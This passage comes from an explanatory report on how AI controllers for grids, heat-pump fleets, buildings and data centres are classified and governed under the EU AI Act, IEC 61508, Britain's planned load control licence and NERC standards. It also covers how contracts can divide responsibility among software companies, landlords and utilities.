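The other route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Alston & Bird list lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and gas appliances among the products covered. An AI system that is a safety component in one of these is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. AI that controls the flame in a gas boiler could qualify. Under the 2026 amendments, a Wi-Fi thermostat doesn't qualify merely because its radio needs an assessment for interference. The amendments also move machinery, such as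 large industrial chillers, to its own regulation, which must include equivalent requirements for AI by August 2028.

### A dispatch tool, a thermostat fleet and an office

A grid operator that buys an AI tool to help decide which power stations and batteries to run may find it hard to tell whether the tool is high-risk. In the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a tool that only forecasts demand is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. Nor is a tool that forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes, even though the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability. A tool that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. An engineer would struggle to separate these two uses, since most control rooms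 would use the same software for both.

None of the examples covers a tool that sends dispatch commands itself. If a wrong command could cause an outage that independent protection would not prevent, the operator should plan for high-risk status. Having a person approve each command would not necessarily change this, because the anomaly tool counts as high-risk even though it only supports people's decisions.

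The thermostat fleet is harder to classify. The directive on critical entities covers companies that provide demand response, so a government could designate a large fleet operator, but many operators will never be designated. The fleet would also have to count as part of running the electricity supply. A company that only lowers its customers' bills probably doesn't meet that condition, while one that sells the grid operator 100 MW of reductions might. The second company could still argue under the draft guidelines that its software only optimises costs. That argument is weaker under the amended Act if a bad command could black out a district.

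An AI system that chooses setpoints in an ordinary office is almost certainly outside the high-risk class, because the office consumes energy but doesn't supply it. The same program could be high-risk in a district heating plant that serves thousands of homes, if the plant's owner is a critical entity and no independent system would keep the heat on.

Data centres are a borderline case. The Commission's examples include an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but exclude AI that improves the centre's service or operations. A cooling controller resembles the excluded tools as long as conventional cooling takes over when the controller fails. Without that backup, a failure could destroy equipment within minutes, and the owner would struggle to describe the controller as only an optimiser.

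One duty in the Act also applies to the office. Suppliers and professional users of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though since July 2026 they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For a building manager, this could mean training the people who monitor the controller and recording their attendance. A resident who runs an AI thermostat at home is not a professional user, so they have no such duty.

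### What a high-risk system has to demonstrate

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, document the design and tests, and build in automatic logging. It must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. For infrastructure uses, the provider assesses its own compliance and needs no outside inspector. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months.

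The 2026 amendments left Article 14, on human oversight, unchanged. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. The article explicitly mentions automation bias. A companion article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

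Article 14 does not require a person to approve every command. An operator can meet it with the arrangements described earlier, such as an override that takes priority over the AI, alarms that leave enough time to act, and drills. To produce a "safe state" in the example house in winter, the stop button has to hand control to the thermostat at 20 °C rather than leave the heat pump off.

The Act requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights for some high-risk systems, but it exempts infrastructure uses. Even if a fleet controller is high-risk, its deployer therefore doesn't have to work out in advance which households would bear most of the discomfort.

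These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems in service, which leaves providers three months to apply it before the first deadline.

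Older systems can remain exempt for much longer. A provider that sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A building owner could therefore install a controller in 2029 that has never met the Act's requirements. Public authorities, however, have to bring the high-risk systems they use into compliance by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a neural network counts as changing its design. A buyer who wants the Act's protections should write them into the contract, with a list of changes that trigger a new assessment.

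### Why the learned controller stays outside the safety function

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working when needed. The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under it, the designer starts with a hazard and defines a safety function, an action that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The designer then decides how reliable that function has to be, on a scale of four safety integrity levels.

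For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the levels correspond to these average chances of failure:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01% |

The mechanical thermostat that starts the heating in the example house at 16 °C is a safety function in this sense. At the breakdown rate assumed earlier for a fallback, it would be at the edge of level 1 if tested yearly and within level 2 if tested monthly. A low failure rate isn't enough to reach a level, because the standard also requires evidence of how the manufacturer designed the thermostat, how the installer checked it and how the owner controls later changes.

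Testers could hardly produce such evidence for a learned controller. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies, they would need about 300 realistic emergencies without a single failure, or about 3,000 to show that it fails in fewer than 0.1%. They would have to start the count again for every new version.

*Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, refers to IEC 61508 for conventional software, whose behaviour established testing methods can cover. It warns that AI may fail in ways that nobody has tested. Because the reliability of an AI component is so hard to determine, Ofgem expects the surrounding system to provide much of the overall reliability. It suggests putting conventional protective systems around the AI to keep the equipment in a safe state.

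IEC 61508 gives little direct guidance on AI. Its tables advise against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above, but they date from 2010 and do not cover modern neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI more fully. It distinguishes between AI that is part of a safety function, AI that is outside the function but can still affect it, and AI that the designer has separated well enough that it has no effect on safety. The report contains no requirements, but a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

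The middle category is easy to overlook. Suppose a controller has no access to the 16 °C thermostat but lets the house cool to 16 °C every week. The thermostat then acts 52 times a year, although the designer assumed at most once. The owner should count how often each protective device acts and treat a rising count as a fault in the AI.

A safety filter can also unintentionally make a learned model part of the safety function. The filter in the cooling plant trials, for example, was itself learned. Such a filter is useful for preventing most violations, but it needs a conventional cut-out behind it before a designer can claim a safety integrity level.

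Keeping safety systems separate from the AI can also help with the law. The Commission's examples leave a maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. A drawing that shows which devices still protect people when the AI sends the worst possible command is therefore both engineering and legal evidence. The tests described earlier, which replace the AI with a dummy, can show that the drawing is accurate.

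### Licences for controlling household devices in Great Britain

Ofgem's AI guidance describes good practice, and a company does not break a rule merely by departing from it. The binding duties are in energy companies' licences, which require them to treat consumers fairly and maintain their ability to operate, whatever software they use. Ofgem considers these rules adequate for AI at present. Companies that follow the guidance would record the basis of AI decisions, name the people responsible for each risk and give users a way to challenge a decision. After an accident, a company whose board had ignored all of the guidance could find it hard to show that it had met its licence conditions.

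Many companies that control household devices have no energy licence, so the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) plans to introduce a load control licence. According to its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, applications will open in March 2027 if Parliament approves the regulations, and companies will need the licence from March 2028. CMS's *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme* explains that controlling loads without a licence or an exemption would be a criminal offence.

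The licence covers two roles, and one company can hold both. A load controller creates or changes the signals that adjust a device's electricity use. A flexibility service provider signs the contract with the household. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* (2025) assigns cybersecurity duties and industry codes to the load controller and consumer protection to the service provider. Both must meet requirements for financial and operational resilience.

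An indirect command can count as load control. CMS gives the example of a supplier whose price signal prompts a home's energy management system to pause car charging. DESNZ's *Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026 consultation draft* also covered companies that control only the timing of a signal, but the government has since removed that part. A company that only decides when to pass on someone else's commands may therefore need no licence, even though timing determines how large a rebound in demand becomes.

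Ofgem has begun to prepare for the scheme. Its *SSES Implementation Decision* (August 2026) includes final guidance on consumer protection and a draft application form. Licensed electricity suppliers will be able to skip some conditions where their existing licence protects consumers, according to Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems*.

The largest fleets would face additional cybersecurity rules under a bill that was before Parliament in June 2026. *Large load controllers*, a government page on the proposal, gives the threshold as 300 MW, based on the total manufacturers' ratings of all the appliances a company can control. That is 150,000 heat pumps of 2 kW, or about 43,000 car chargers of 7 kW. The fleet of 100,000 heat pumps from the earlier examples would be rated at 200 MW, below the threshold, even though it could instantly raise demand by 100 MW after an event.

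### North America

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the companies that own, operate or use the bulk power system, which is broadly power stations and high-voltage lines. Regulators can fine companies that break them. The standards set out what a company has to achieve, such as keeping lines within their limits and protecting critical computer systems, and they require certified staff in the control room. They apply whatever tools a company uses, so it is still in breach if an operator overloads a line because an AI system recommended it.

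NERC's publications on AI add no duties to these. According to the American Public Power Association, a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations notes how quickly products are reaching the market while the grid becomes more complex. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Department of Energy after a 2023 executive order on AI, emphasizes how AI could support reliability.

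Advisory tools fit this framework most easily, because a certified operator still makes the decision. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as decision support that gives the Texas grid operator's staff real-time recommendations. A system that issued commands by itself would raise questions that the standards were not written to answer, such as whose certification covers a decision that no person made. A company planning such a system should consult its regional reliability body before building it.

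Federal standards largely do not cover local distribution. The thermostats that Xcel locked in Colorado were subject to the terms of a utility programme, and state commissions oversee such programmes. New York's audit of utilities, which Walton reported in 2026, found a risk in their "growing dependency" on AI.

A utility can measure its dependence on AI before an auditor asks about it. An inventory could list each AI system, what it can command, who is responsible for it, and when staff last worked a full shift without it. If operators use a system every day and the inventory has no date for such a shift, the utility does not know whether it could manage without that system. The monthly drills described earlier would supply these dates.

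### When the AI, the building and the grid have different owners

Suppose a landlord owns a block of flats, a software company runs the heating with AI, and a utility pays for reductions in demand. If one flat cools to 15 °C during a reduction, each party can blame the others, because the utility requested the reduction, the software chose the flat, and the landlord never fitted a thermometer in the flat's bedroom.

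Legal responsibility varies by jurisdiction. If the system counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act, the software company would be responsible for its design as the provider, and the company using it professionally would be responsible for its operation as the deployer. In Great Britain from 2028, the load controller would be responsible for the signals and the flexibility service provider for the household's contract. In the United States, a utility can share responsibility for its customer's conduct, as in the Linde case.

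None of these rules assigns every task, so the contract has to. For the block of flats, it could divide them like this:

| Task | Who answers for it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The software respects its limits | Software company | Test results, version history, known failure modes |
| Each flat has a working thermometer and fallback | Landlord | Calibration and drill records |
| The event's size, length and staged release | Utility | Signed approval and the commands it sent |
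| Residents understand the event and can leave it | Company that signed them up | The terms they accepted and a log of overrides |
| Someone responds when a flat gets too cold | One named company, day and night | Alarm and response times |

The last row matters most during an event, because if the contract requires the alarm to go to all three companies, each may assume another has responded.

Under the AI Act, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by putting it to a new use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then hand over technical documents, explain known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A utility that bought an office optimiser on those terms and used it to run a district heating plant would have to meet the provider's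 duties with little of the information it needed. A utility planning such a use should ask for written permission and the documents before it buys.

The buyer also has to make its needs clear. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines don't require a critical entity to tell suppliers about its designation. It can instead ask for compliance with the Act's high-risk rules in its purchasing documents. If it does neither, the supplier may have no reason to expect the Act to apply.

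Liability for injuries is separate from compliance. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective controller can seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, whether or not the controller is high-risk under the AI Act. This liability gives the supplier of an ordinary thermostat a reason to keep good test records, even though the AI Act gives it none.

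### Buildings and fleets that the rules miss

For ordinary buildings, infrastructure law offers almost no protection against a controller that cuts heating to save money. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't cover a typical office or block of flats, NERC's standards cover only the high-voltage grid, and many housing codes regulate what the heating can do rather than how software runs it. A landlord or tenant can partly fill this gap by writing the controller's objective specification and hard limits into the lease or supply contract, so that a court can enforce a minimum of 18 °C even where no regulator would.

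Several small fleets that use the same software can fail together. Five companies that each control 200 MW of heat pumps would all stay below the British threshold of 300 MW, but one faulty update to their shared software could switch 1,000 MW at once. The proposed rules also cover intermediaries that act for a large load controller, but it is less clear that they would cover a supplier that only licenses its software to several smaller ones. A network company could ask each fleet operator which software it runs and plan for a shared failure, as NERC wants grid planners to do for data centres with similar settings.

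The British licence may also exempt small companies. Mondaq reports that a government consultation that closed on 7 September 2026 considered exemptions for small load controllers and service providers. A megawatt threshold would be a poor way to decide which companies need consumer protection rules, because a company that controls 500 homes can leave them all cold even though it is too small to threaten the grid. The government could exempt such a company from the grid-related conditions but still apply the consumer protection ones.

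A company of any size would also be exempt from licensing if it controls devices only for the customer's benefit, such as a lower bill, and sells nothing to grid operators or wholesale traders. The government reasons that this activity differs in purpose and effect from flexibility that supports the electricity system. The purpose does differ, but the effect on a street's electricity load may be the same, as with the water heaters that all moved to the cheapest hours of the night. If a company ran such a fleet under this exemption, limits on the fleet's combined load would have to come from the devices or the local network.
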